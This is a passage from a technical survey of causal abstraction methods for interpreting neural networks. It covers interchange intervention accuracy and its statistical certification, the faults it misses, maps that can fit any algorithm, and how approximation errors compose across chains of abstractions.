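An IIA of 70% could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong on every input or exactly right on most of them. Pîslar and colleagues look for the second case by letting different high-level models describe different inputs. They draw a graph with a node for each input, and weight the edge between two inputs by 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on whether neither, one or both of the swaps between them match. A greedy search then gives each high-level model the largest group of inputs it can find whose average edge weight stays above a chosen IIA. The remaining inputs go to a trivial model with no internal structure beyond the answer itself. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that don't go to the trivial model.

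They tested this on GPT-2 small trained to evaluate logical expressions, a task with 64 possible inputs. When they required an IIA of 100%, single models covered at most 50% of the inputs, while two combinations of models covered 75% and 88%. The combinations lost their advantage when the required IIA was lowered to 80%, because single models then covered all the inputs too.

These percentages count inputs, but the evidence comes from swaps between pairs of inputs, and the search scores only pairs within the same group. If the 88% consisted of two groups of 28 inputs each, the successful swaps would involve about 38% of all pairs, and the combined model would not cover the rest.

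In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a similar graph to find out why a hypothesis fails. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly and connect two inputs if the swaps match in both directions. They then search for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

In Li and colleagues' simplest test, GPT-2 small computes "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each condition is true half of the time. Distributed alignment search found a direction in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. But the graph split into inputs where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false and inputs where it is true, which suggests that the direction holds only $o_3$. If so, the output after a swap always matches the source's answer when the source's $o_3$ is true. When the source's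 $o_3$ is false, the two match only if "$o_1$ and $o_2$" has the same value in both inputs, which has a probability of $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. The expected IIA is then $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.625 \approx 0.81$, close to the measured value. Li and colleagues recovered the whole formula by repeating the procedure on "$o_1$ and $o_2$".

They also studied a model that reads ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and has to say who filled the cup. They hypothesized that it looks up the answer by the sentence's position. Only 24% of input pairs were connected, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three sentences and the last one. Restricting new inputs to those four positions gave an IIA of 90%. A classifier based on the model's internal features selected inputs with an IIA of 98%.

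In a third test, Li and colleagues tried to isolate Llama-3.1-8B's representation of the language spoken in a city. The IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. The high scores are weak evidence, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing. Li and colleagues also conclude that the directions distinguish a few large language groups and don't represent language in general. The same caution applies to the logic task, where the answer is always "true" if "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true, so no swap within that group should change the answer. High IIA within a group supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the group's members differ in the variable being swapped.

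### How certain an estimated score is

The addition task has 1,000 inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs, and ordinary text has far more, so researchers usually estimate IIA from a random sample. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* attaches confidence statements to such estimates. If the number of swaps $n$ is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability $1-\delta$ that the estimate is within

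$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value. To be within 0.05 with 95% confidence, one needs 738 swaps.

This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, since every check is another chance to be misled. A confidence sequence avoids this problem because it is valid at all sample sizes at once. The simplest version replaces $\delta$ at the $n$-th swap with $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, which sums to $\delta$ over all $n$. After 1,141 swaps, this makes the margin 0.089 instead of 0.040.

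A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of the IIA, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were the true one. In a fair game, the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, so one can discard any value against which it does. This method improves most on Hoeffding's inequality when almost all swaps have the same result.

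Asiaee tested both versions on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using simplified models that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each trial swapped every retained unit between two images with some probability. At a swap probability of 0.1, the best model had an estimated IIA of 0.990. Certifying that its IIA was at least 0.90 took 64 trials with the betting method and 1,141 with the simpler sequence. The betting method needed 131 trials when sampling concentrated on swaps that seemed likely to fail, with weights to correct for the uneven sampling. Such targeted sampling is more useful for finding failures than for certifying a good model.

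At a swap probability of 0.5, the same model's estimated IIA was 0.689, and none of the 12 simplified models reached 0.90. The models were unchanged, but a typical trial replaced about 128 of the 256 retained units instead of about 26. More trials would narrow the interval around either estimate, but wouldn't help a researcher choose the swap probability.

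## What a high score leaves untested

A high IIA with a narrow interval shows only that the two models agree on the kind of swap sampled. The high-level model can still be wrong about the steps that lead to an answer or about the parts of the network it leaves out. Its score can also depend on the map between the models or on a narrow choice of inputs.

### Wrong steps and ignored parts

In July 2026, Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems, each with a widely accepted high-level description. The systems include a gas of interacting particles, a population of predators and prey, a gene network and a 6502 processor. They also built six small cases in which observation alone can't easily distinguish a wrong description from the right one.

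One of the small systems computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$. The wrong high-level model is

$$m = 3x, \qquad z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3.$$

The system and the model both give $z = 2x + 3$, because the model's second equation compensates for the error in its first. On $x = 3$, the system has $m = 6$ and the model has $m = 9$, but both output 9. If we force $m$ to 6 in both, the system still outputs 9, but the model outputs 7.

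IIA misses this error because each model takes $m$ from its own run on the source input. With $x = 3$ as the source, the swap puts 6 into the system and 9 into the high-level model, so the outputs agree again. They agree for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%.

IIA's result is partly defensible here. The model's $m$ is always 1.5 times the system's, so an abstraction map that multiplied $m$ by 1.5 would make the model exact. The model is wrong only if $m$ has to be the same quantity in the model and the system, such as a temperature in the same unit. Hidden activations have no natural unit, so it is less clear that $3x$ is a mistake when the system is a network.

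Another case has no such defence. The high-level model is a chain in which $M$ copies $X$ and $Y$ copies $M$, and it leaves out two variables, $a$ and $b$. In the faulty system,

$$y = m \text{ or } (a \text{ xor } b),$$

where "$a$ xor $b$" is true if exactly one of the two is 1. Both are 0 unless someone intervenes, so $y$ equals $m$ on every input. But forcing $a$ to 1 while $m$ is 0 changes $y$ to 1. IIA can't detect this, since it only swaps variables that the high-level model includes. Even a test of $a$ and $b$ would miss the fault if it always set them to the same value.

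### Including the unmapped variables in the test

Méloux and colleagues propose the causal abstraction error (CAE), which averages the distance between the two routes around the square over interventions sampled top-down or bottom-up. Each test sets randomly chosen variables to random values. Some tests also set the unmapped variables to random values but leave the high-level model unchanged, because under that model these variables should have no effect.

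In the faulty system above, if $a$ and $b$ are set independently at random, they differ half the time. If $m$ is also 0 half the time, the fault shows in a quarter of the tests, and 11 tests give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The table gives the results for all six cases. A metric detects a fault if its scores for the right and wrong descriptions differ significantly over 100 runs.

| Fault | IIA | CAE without unmapped variables | CAE |
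|---|---|---|---|
| An unmapped resource changes the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Hidden path through $a$ and $b$ | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| $m = 3x$ instead of $2x$ | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Model says $m$ causes $y$, but only $x$ does | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Model is wrong about a state that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Model says only $x$ causes $y$, but $m$ does | Missed | Detected | Detected |

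The first three misses follow from the usual definition of IIA, but two of the other results don't. Ordinary swaps only use states that some input produces, so they should miss the fifth fault. They should detect the last one, where the system computes $m = 2x + 1$ and $y = 1.5m + 0.5$ and the model has $y = 3x + 2$. Swapping $m$ from $x = 2$ into a run on $x = 1$ gives $y = 8$ in the system and 5 in the model. These two results probably reflect how Méloux and colleagues implemented IIA.

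In most of the systems, CAE needed about 30 interventions to separate right from wrong descriptions almost every time. The gas simulation needed more because it is noisier. Sampling direction sometimes mattered too. For one fault in the gene network, the top-down version needed 25 to 30 interventions and the bottom-up version needed more.

The number of interventions needed depends on how rarely a fault shows, so thirty will not always be enough. Méloux and colleagues measured this on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which a compiler had built to rank the tokens in a sequence. The wrong high-level model gave the first token the highest rank whenever it should have had the lowest. With $\ell$ tokens, this happens in one sequence out of $\ell$, and a 95% chance of detection took about $2.5\ell$ interventions. In general, detecting a fault that shows in a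 fraction $p$ of cases takes on the order of $1/p$ interventions, regardless of the network's size.

There is less evidence for the test of unmapped variables than for CAE as a whole, because only two of the ten main systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, have any unmapped variables to overwrite. The test can also make faults harder to detect. For the fault in a state that no input produces, random changes to unmapped variables sometimes pushed the system into that state even when the description was right, which raised the right description's score. All the high-level models are deterministic, so the benchmark doesn't test how CAE handles models with their own randomness.

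The choice of which variables to overwrite also matters. In the earlier network that compares two pairs of inputs, the second hidden layer is unmapped, but it carries the signal from the first layer to the output. Overwriting it with random values would change the output and count against a correct description. Méloux and colleagues put such internal variables in a separate category and don't overwrite them. For a trained network, a researcher would have to decide which omitted units are internal in this sense and which should have no effect.

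### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues built all their abstraction maps by hand, and they acknowledge that CAE does not rule out a map designed just to pass. This matters for trained networks, where researchers usually search for the map.

Geiger and colleagues give an example with two circuits. The first is the earlier logic-gate model, which compares each pair of inputs separately, in $B_1$ and $B_2$, and then compares the results. In the second, $D_1$ does the same as $B_1$, but $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. Nothing depends on $D_1$, and no variable records whether the last two inputs are equal.

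But a change of variables turns the second circuit into the first. Let $E$ be 1 if $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree and 0 otherwise. $E$ always equals $B_2$, and replacing $D_2$ with $E$ loses no information, since $D_1$ and $E$ determine $D_2$. Suppose $D_1$, $D_2$ and $E$ are all 1 in the base run, and we copy $D_1 = 0$ from a source run while keeping $E$ at 1. Since $E = 1$ means that $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, $D_2$ becomes 0 and the output changes from 1 to 0, as in the first circuit. Every such swap matches, so the IIA is 100%. If we swap $D_1$ without changing variables, the output never changes, which is right only when the base and source have the same value of $D_1$. The change of variables makes $D_1$ appear to matter because holding $E$ fixed changes $D_2$ whenever $D_1$ changes.

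*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an exact abstraction remains exact after any one-to-one recoding of the low-level states, so we can't tell from exactness alone where in a network a high-level variable is.

With no limit on the recoding, swaps can't even rule out an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some recoding gives a perfect match between any algorithm and any network under five conditions:

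- One could number all the possible inputs, as one can with finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer is the network's clear first choice for some setting of the activations.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
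- The network and the algorithm both solve the task.

The authors consider these conditions reasonable. For example, they prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.

The proof uses the recoding as a lookup table. Since different inputs produce different activations, the activations determine the input and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm, even variables the network doesn't use. A swap creates combinations of recoded values that no input produces. There are at most as many of these combinations as there are whole numbers, but a region of activations produces each answer, because small changes to the activations don't alter a clear first choice. One can therefore assign every new combination to an unused activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

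Such a recoding could exist without being learnable, so Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible recodings. On the earlier task with two pairs of objects, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first two, which seemed to show where the network held each comparison. With non-linear recodings, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, both for an algorithm that makes the two comparisons separately and for one that separates out only the first. IIA exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights. But for an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of recoding. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their recoding networks were too small for this algorithm.

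They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one variable is the order in which the names appear. Non-linear recodings reached a perfect IIA even on models with random weights, which can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's fifth condition. But with rotations, IIA rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

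### Restricting the map or changing the test

The obvious fix is to allow only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues hold that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of allowed maps, such as linear ones. They compare the problem of unrestricted maps to one that Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised for early theories of computation. If any map between physical and computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any program.

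Linear maps can miss variables that a network stores in other ways. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude, so no linear map separates the positions. In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained language model represents non-linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that language models represent some concepts this way.

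Another reply is to test a map on new data. To be useful, the new data must differ from the training data in something the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. An ordinary train-test split is not enough, since the near-perfect scores above came from held-out examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map's IIA was low. The map had apparently depended on particular names, whereas the algorithm should work for any name.

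One can also weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the two. They point out that researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations, and never settled it.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

In November 2026, *Parasite Features* showed that linear maps can also mislead. A linear map can combine a direction that distinguishes the inputs with another that changes the output, even if the network never connects the two.

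A simplified version of the paper's addition example shows how. Suppose that a layer has a direction whose value $c$ is 1 if the last digits of two numbers add up to 10 or more, so that there is a carry, and −1 otherwise. Later layers ignore $c$ because the network handles the carry elsewhere. A second direction has a value $t$, which is normally 0. Pushing $t$ to 2 raises the answer by 10, and pushing it to −2 lowers the answer by 10. Now use the coordinates

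$$u = c, \qquad v = t - c.$$

If we copy $u$ from a source run and keep the base's $v$, then $t$ becomes $c_s - c_b$, where $c_s$ and $c_b$ are the values of $c$ on the source and the base. This is 2 if the swap adds a carry, −2 if it removes one, and 0 if it does neither. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, the answer falls from 91 to 81, as it would if $u$ were the carry. Every other swap also matches this interpretation, although $c$ has no effect on any ordinary answer.

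The authors found such a map in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Rotations alone had failed to find the carry there, but a rotation followed by an arbitrary linear map on two of the resulting coordinates worked well in several layers. Removing the two-dimensional subspace found this way lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the one the map found may matter slightly. Networks can also compensate for a missing part, as the authors acknowledge. The result is still strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on these directions, but it doesn't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in the model.

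The paper also tested how the answer changed when activations were moved to many points in the two-dimensional subspace. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but both lay in the region where the answer stays the same. The regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 were separated along the other diagonal. The result was different for a feature that the network does use, the agreement of a verb with a singular or plural subject. Singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively.

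A researcher can check for this problem by testing a hypothesis that is surely false. One study trained maps for a rule by which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are", and found strong effects in Pythia-1B, a model that handles ordinary agreement well. It was also able to change sums by amounts other than 10 using the carry direction. If a method also finds false rules, its success with a plausible rule is weak evidence that the model uses that rule.

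### Inputs that never vary separately

A description can name the wrong cause even when the map is simple and the match is exact. Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The hidden unit $x_3$ copies $x_1$, the hidden unit $x_4$ copies $x_2$, and the output $x_5$ copies $x_3$, so the output depends on $x_1$ and not on $x_2$. But suppose the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

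The high-level model is a chain, $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to Y_3$, in which each variable copies the one before. We read $Y_1$ off $x_2$, $Y_2$ off $x_3$ and $Y_3$ off $x_5$. On the input (0, 0), forcing $x_3$ to 1 makes the network output 1, which translates to $(Y_1, Y_2, Y_3) = (0, 1, 1)$. Forcing $Y_2$ to 1 in the high-level model when $Y_1$ is 0 gives the same values. The two models agree in all the other cases, so the abstraction is exact, although it presents $x_2$ as the cause of the output. But on the input (1, 0), the network outputs 1 and the high-level model predicts 0.

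Interventions on the hidden units don't reveal the mistake when we read $Y_2$ from $x_3$, because overwriting the unmapped $x_4$ doesn't change the output, which is what the high-level model predicts. They would reveal it if we had read $Y_2$ from $x_4$, because setting $x_4$ has no effect on the output. We need an input where $x_1 \ne x_2$ to tell which of the two matters.

People study a network's mechanism partly to predict what it will do in new cases. Someone who finds that a network adds two numbers can predict its answer to a sum that nobody has tried. The high-level model's predictions are always right when the inputs are equal, but someone who thinks that $x_2$ causes the output will be wrong in both cases where $x_1 \neq x_2$. Adding the condition $x_1 = x_2$ to the model would prevent these false predictions, but the model would still name the wrong cause.

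A graded error doesn't solve this problem by itself. If a fraction $q$ of cases have unequal inputs, the mean output error without interventions is $q$, and finding the mistake takes on the order of $1/q$ tests. If $q$ is zero, no number of tests will find it. A finite set of inputs also can't rule out every such mistake, because one can always build a network that fits the description on those inputs but not on another.

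Trained networks can show the same problem. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) uses images of digits for which two causal models give the same answers, one based on the digits' shapes and the other on their colours. Image networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when an edit changed a single variable, by replacing a digit or recolouring it, the networks disagreed with the shape-based model half the time, because they had learned to use colour.

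The paper proves that more observations of the same kind would not help. Whatever high-level model an observer reports, some network that fits all the observations will contradict it on at least 36% of the interventions studied. Interventions can instead eliminate candidates from a list of 64 high-level models. The remaining candidates predict the network's answers to all the interventions studied, as long as the list included a correct model.

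## Chaining one abstraction on another: when the errors add

If one exact abstraction follows another, the combined abstraction is exact too. Approximate abstractions don't always combine this well. Let $M$ be a network, $M'$ a coarser model of it, and $M''$ a still coarser model of $M'$. Suppose the error between $M$ and $M'$ is small, and so is the error between $M'$ and $M''$. We would like to avoid comparing $M''$ with $M$ directly, since $M'$ usually takes much less compute to run than $M$. Whether the two small errors guarantee that $M''$ is close to $M$ depends on how we measure the distance between outcomes and how we combine the distances from different interventions.

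### Two small steps and one large error

Rischel and Weichwald give an example in which two small errors lead to a large one. A room has two air conditioners, each with settings from 1 to 100. Unless someone intervenes, the settings are independent and equally likely. The temperature $T$ also runs from 1 to 100, and the probability that $T = n$ is proportional to

- $1/n^2$ if both air conditioners are at 100,
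- $1/n^3$ if only the first is at 100,
- $1/100^n$ if the first is at any other setting.

The model $M'$ removes the second air conditioner's influence on the temperature but keeps the right distribution of $T$ for each setting of the first. When the first is at 100, $M'$ therefore mixes the $1/n^2$ and $1/n^3$ distributions in proportions of 1% and 99%. The model $M''$ removes the first air conditioner's influence in the same way, so it always predicts the same distribution. If we force both air conditioners to 100, the three models give these probabilities:

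| Model | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ | $T = 3$ | $T \ge 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 0.6116 | 0.1529 | 0.0680 | 0.1675 |
| $M'$ | 0.8297 | 0.1045 | 0.0312 | 0.0346 |
| $M''$ | 0.9884 | 0.0108 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

Rischel and Weichwald first compare the models by KL divergence, which averages the log ratio of two distributions under the first one. It is 0.22 from $M$ to $M'$ and 0.39 from $M'$ to $M''$, which add up to 0.61. But from $M$ to $M''$ it is 1.52. $M$ predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, while $M''$ does so in about 1.2%. (The paper has 0.01% here, apparently by mistake, since its own definitions give 1.2%.)

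We can see what went wrong by splitting the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{KL}(M, M'') = \mathrm{KL}(M, M') + \sum_n M(n) \ln \frac{M'(n)}{M''(n)}.$$

The last sum has the same form as the divergence from $M'$ to $M''$, but it is weighted by $M$ instead of $M'$. The second simplification fails at temperatures of 4 and above, where $M'$ gives about 100 times as much probability as $M''$ and the logarithm of the ratio is about 4.6. The first simplification made these temperatures rare in $M'$, so they contribute only 0.16 to the divergence from $M'$ to $M''$. $M$ predicts them almost five times as often, so they contribute 0.77 to the last sum. In total, the last sum is 1.30, while the divergence from $M'$ to $M''$ is 0.39.

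No formula in terms of the two steps' divergences can bound the composite's divergence. Rischel and Weichwald prove that both steps can have divergences below any $\epsilon > 0$ while the composite's exceeds any chosen number. They start with distributions on the positive whole numbers, with $r$ proportional to $1/n^2$, $q$ to $1/n^3$ and $p$ to $1/2^n$. The log ratio of $q$ to $p$ grows about as fast as $n$. Its average under $q$ behaves like $\sum n/n^3 = \sum 1/n^2$, which is finite, so $\mathrm{KL}(q, p)$ is finite. Its average under $r$ behaves like $\sum n/n^2 = \sum 1/n$, which is infinite. The log ratio of $r$ to $q$ grows only like $\ln n$, so $\mathrm{KL}(r, q)$ is finite, but $\mathrm{KL}(r, p)$ is infinite. Blending $r$ and $p$ with a large share of $q$ makes the two finite divergences arbitrarily small and leaves the third infinite. Lumping together all numbers beyond some large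 $N$ then gives an example with finitely many outcomes, where the third divergence is finite but can be made arbitrarily large.

### Distances for which the errors add

The Jensen-Shannon distance and the total variation distance (TV) behave better. If $m = \tfrac12(p + q)$ is the average of two distributions, the Jensen-Shannon distance between them is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p, m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q, m)}.$$

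The average $m$ is always at least half as large as $p$ and at least half as large as $q$, so no log ratio in the Jensen-Shannon distance can exceed $\ln 2$. A single rare outcome therefore can't dominate it, as it can dominate KL divergence. For the air conditioners, the three measures are:

| Measure | $M$ to $M'$ | $M'$ to $M''$ | Sum | $M$ to $M''$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
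| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Total variation distance | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The two steps' errors, measured in total variation, add exactly here. Both steps raise the probability of $T = 1$ and lower all the others, so the changes never cancel.

Rischel and Weichwald prove that with the Jensen-Shannon distance the composite can never do worse than the sum. In their framework, each step comes with an abstraction map and a distribution over low-level interventions for every high-level one. To score the step from $M$ to $M'$, we take an intervention on $M'$ and compare two distributions of outcomes. One comes from running $M'$. For the other, we draw a matching intervention on $M$, run $M$, and apply the abstraction map to the result. The error of the step is the largest distance over all interventions on $M'$. The theorem is

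$$\text{error}(M \to M'') \le \text{error}(M \to M') + \text{error}(M' \to M'').$$

To prove it, let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the abstraction maps of the two steps and fix an intervention $j$ on $M''$. It gives us three distributions over the states of $M''$:

- $P''$ comes from running $M''$ under $j$.
- $P'$ comes from drawing an intervention on $M'$ that matches $j$, running $M'$, and applying $\tau_2$.
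- $P$ comes from drawing the same kind of intervention on $M'$, then one on the network that matches it, running the network, and applying $\tau_1$ and then $\tau_2$.

The distance between $P$ and $P''$ is the composite's error for $j$, and we can bound it as follows:

1. By the triangle inequality, $d(P, P'') \le d(P, P') + d(P', P'')$.
2. The distance $d(P', P'')$ is at most the error of the second step, by definition.
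3. For any single intervention on $M'$, the outcome of $M'$ and the translated outcome of the network are at most the error of the first step apart, also by definition.
4. We get $P'$ and $P$ from these outcomes by drawing the intervention on $M'$ at random and applying $\tau_2$. Both operations are the same for the two models, and neither can push the distance above its largest value in step 3. So $d(P, P')$ is at most the error of the first step.
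5. This holds for every $j$, including the one with the largest composite error.

Step 4 holds for the following reason. If a coin toss decides which of two distributions an outcome is drawn from, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance, is the information the outcome gives about the toss. The map $\tau_2$ uses only the outcome, so applying it can't add information about the toss. When the intervention is drawn at random, telling an observer which one came up can only increase what they learn about the toss. Even then, they learn no more on average than under the most informative intervention.

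The proof therefore uses two properties of the distance: it satisfies the triangle inequality, and further processing never enlarges it. Total variation has both, so the theorem also holds for it. KL divergence and the Jensen-Shannon divergence without its square root have only the second. For the air conditioners, the two steps have Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.040 and 0.046, while the composite's is 0.139, which is more than their sum. The excess is limited, because the square root of the composite's divergence is at most the sum of the steps' square roots. If both steps have divergence $a$, the composite has at most $(\sqrt a + \sqrt a)^2 = 4a$. Rischel and Weichwald note that a weaker inequality of this sort can be good enough, and that the measure doesn't have to be symmetric. It only needs to give some useful bound on the composite.

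The sum is an upper limit, and the true error may be far below it. If $M'$ predicts outputs that are slightly too high and $M''$ lowers them, $M''$ can be closer to the network than $M'$ is. The map $\tau_2$ may also discard the detail that $M'$ gets wrong. But the triangle inequality also implies that the composite's error is at least the second error minus the first, so if the first error is small and the second is large, the composite's error is large too. The upper limit becomes useless over long chains. Twenty steps with a total variation error of 0.05 each give a limit of 1, which holds for any two models.

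Rischel and Weichwald also apply the theorem to chains that begin with the real world. A modeller often has a trusted reference model but can't measure its distance from reality exactly. They describe a game that would estimate this distance. One player picks an intervention and tosses a coin to decide whether to carry it out in the real system or sample a result from the model. The other player sees the result and states a probability that it is real, which is scored by a rule that rewards honest estimates. The highest possible average score equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model and reality. If the reference model is within $e$ of reality and a simplified version is within $\varepsilon$ of the reference model, the simplified version is within $e + \varepsilon$ of reality, and establishing this requires no new experiments. This last argument is informal because it assumes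 that people measure and intervene in corresponding ways for both models.

The paper presents this in the language of category theory, which studies objects through the maps between them and how those maps combine. Here, the objects are causal models with finitely many states, and the maps are abstractions, each with its error attached. In these terms, the theorem is that maps can be combined, and the combined map's error is at most the sum of their errors. This mostly adds generality, because the proof uses only the two properties of the distance and so applies to any other distance that has them. The category theory doesn't make the bound tighter, and the five steps above don't need it.

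### Different routes and uneven cells

Zennaro and colleagues chose the Jensen-Shannon distance for the same reason. They state that it makes interventional consistency (IC), and other measures in their family of four, compositional. For IC, which starts from a low-level intervention and ends with a high-level outcome, the proof is the same as before. With $\mu$, $\mu'$ and $\mu''$ for running the three models, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ for translating both interventions and outcomes,

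$$d(\tau_2\tau_1\mu,\ \mu''\tau_2\tau_1) \le d(\tau_2\tau_1\mu,\ \tau_2\mu'\tau_1) + d(\tau_2\mu'\tau_1,\ \mu''\tau_2\tau_1).$$

The first distance on the right is at most the IC of the first step, because $\tau_2$ can't enlarge it, and the second is at most the IC of the second step.

The other three measures also map high-level values down, by spreading each value evenly over its cell. The same proof works if the composite maps down in two stages, from $M''$ to $M'$ and then to $M$. But spreading a value directly over the network's states can give a different result. Suppose a network has ten activations and outputs "yes" for one of them and "no" for the other nine. $M'$ has one cell for the "yes" activation and one for the rest, and is exact. $M''$ merges these two cells and outputs "yes" half of the time, which matches $M'$ when we spread the merged cell evenly over the two original cells.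 Both steps therefore have zero error on the measure that starts and ends at the high level (ISIL). But if we spread the merged cell evenly over all ten activations, the network outputs "yes" only 10% of the time, so the composite's total variation error is 0.4.

Méloux and colleagues object that the way these measures handle randomness stops valid abstractions from composing. The ten activations show how this can happen. IC avoids the problem because it involves no spreading. The other measures avoid it if all the cells being merged are the same size, or if the researcher specifies how to choose low-level interventions, as Rischel and Weichwald require.

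### Maps that stretch distances

A measure can satisfy the triangle inequality and still fail the other requirement, that applying the same map to two distributions never increases the distance between them. Rischel and Weichwald's example is the Wasserstein (or Kantorovich) distance. Take one space with two points that are 1 apart, and another with two points that are 2 apart. In the first space, one distribution puts all its probability on the first point and the other puts all of it on the second, so the distance between them is 1. Mapping each point to its counterpart in the second space only relabels the points, but it increases the distance to 2.

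In a chain of models, a change of units has this effect. If $M'$ predicts a variable $S$ with an error of 0.1, and $M''$ is an exact copy of $M'$ that records $S$ in thousandths, the errors of the two steps are 0.1 and 0, but the error of the composite is 100. The usual fix is to allow only maps that never increase a distance, which mathematicians call short maps. A more general bound is

$$\text{error}(M \to M'') \le K \cdot \text{error}(M \to M') + \text{error}(M' \to M''),$$

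where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\tau_2$, the largest factor by which it stretches a distance. The proof only changes in step 4, where applying $\tau_2$ may now enlarge the distance by a factor of up to $K$.

Choosing sensible units for $M''$ removes the problem in the example, but some maps stretch distances in any units. If $M'$ has a continuous variable and $M''$ only records whether it exceeds 0.5, the map sends 0.4999 and 0.5001 to different values. It does the same to any closer pair on either side of the threshold, so no finite $K$ works for all of them. The Jensen-Shannon and total variation distances can be chained safely through such a map because they already count 0.4999 and 0.5001 as completely different outcomes. However, they can also give $M'$ a large error for a tiny numerical mistake. A researcher who wants small mistakes to count as small has to check that the next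 map doesn't magnify them.

### Approximating before or after abstracting

Beckers and colleagues study two-step chains that combine an exact abstraction with an approximation, which changes a model's equations but keeps its variables. The order of the steps matters. In their ideal gas law example, one can first assume that the particles collide without friction, which is an approximation, and then replace their kinetic energies with a temperature, which is an abstraction.

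If the exact abstraction comes first, the approximation error carries over unchanged (their Proposition 5.1). Suppose $H$ is an exact abstraction of $L$, and $H'$ is never more than $\alpha$ from $H$. The translated state of $L$ equals the state of $H$, so it is within $\alpha$ of the state of $H'$.

If the approximation comes first, we measure its error in low-level states. Suppose that $L'$ is never more than $\alpha$ from $L$, and that $H$ is an exact abstraction of $L'$. Then $H$ is within $k\alpha$ of $L$, where

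$$k = \max_{i,\,u} \frac{d_H\big(\tau(L(u,i)),\ \tau(L'(u,i))\big)}{d_L\big(L(u,i),\ L'(u,i)\big)}.$$

This is Proposition 5.2. The two metrics, $d_L$ on low-level states and $d_H$ on high-level ones, may be largely unrelated, and $k$ converts between them. Suppose $d_L$ is the largest difference in any single unit, and the approximation is off by 0.001 in each of 1,000 units, always in the same direction. The high-level error is then 1 if $\tau$ sums the units ($k = 1{,}000$), but only 0.001 if it averages them ($k = 1$).

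Both propositions are special cases of the bound with $K$ in which one of the two errors is zero. The factor $k$ is never larger than $K$, because it covers only pairs of states that the two models reach under the same intervention. It gives a sharper bound but is not very practical, because computing it exactly means running both low-level models under every intervention and translating the results, and the same runs would be enough to measure the final error directly. The factor $K$ depends only on $\tau$ and the two metrics, so one can compute it before running either model.

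Conversely, we can sometimes split an approximate abstraction into an approximation and an exact abstraction, but the order can matter. Take the small network with $Y = A + 1.1B$ and the coarse model $Y = S$, where $S = A + B$. We can first approximate the network by $Y = A + B$ and then abstract exactly to the coarse model. We can't do the exact abstraction first, because no equation computes the network's $Y$ exactly from $S$.

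Beckers and colleagues give an example that fails in that order for another reason. In the low-level model, $X_1$ copies an outside input, $X_2$ copies $X_1$, and $X_3$ copies $X_2$. The high-level model has one variable for $X_1$ and $X_3$ together and another for $X_2$. Forcing $X_1$ and $X_3$ can change $X_2$, and forcing $X_2$ changes $X_3$, so each high-level variable would have to influence the other. The theory only covers models without such loops, so no exact high-level model exists. The same thing would happen in a network if one variable combined units from layers 1 and 3 and another combined units from layer 2.

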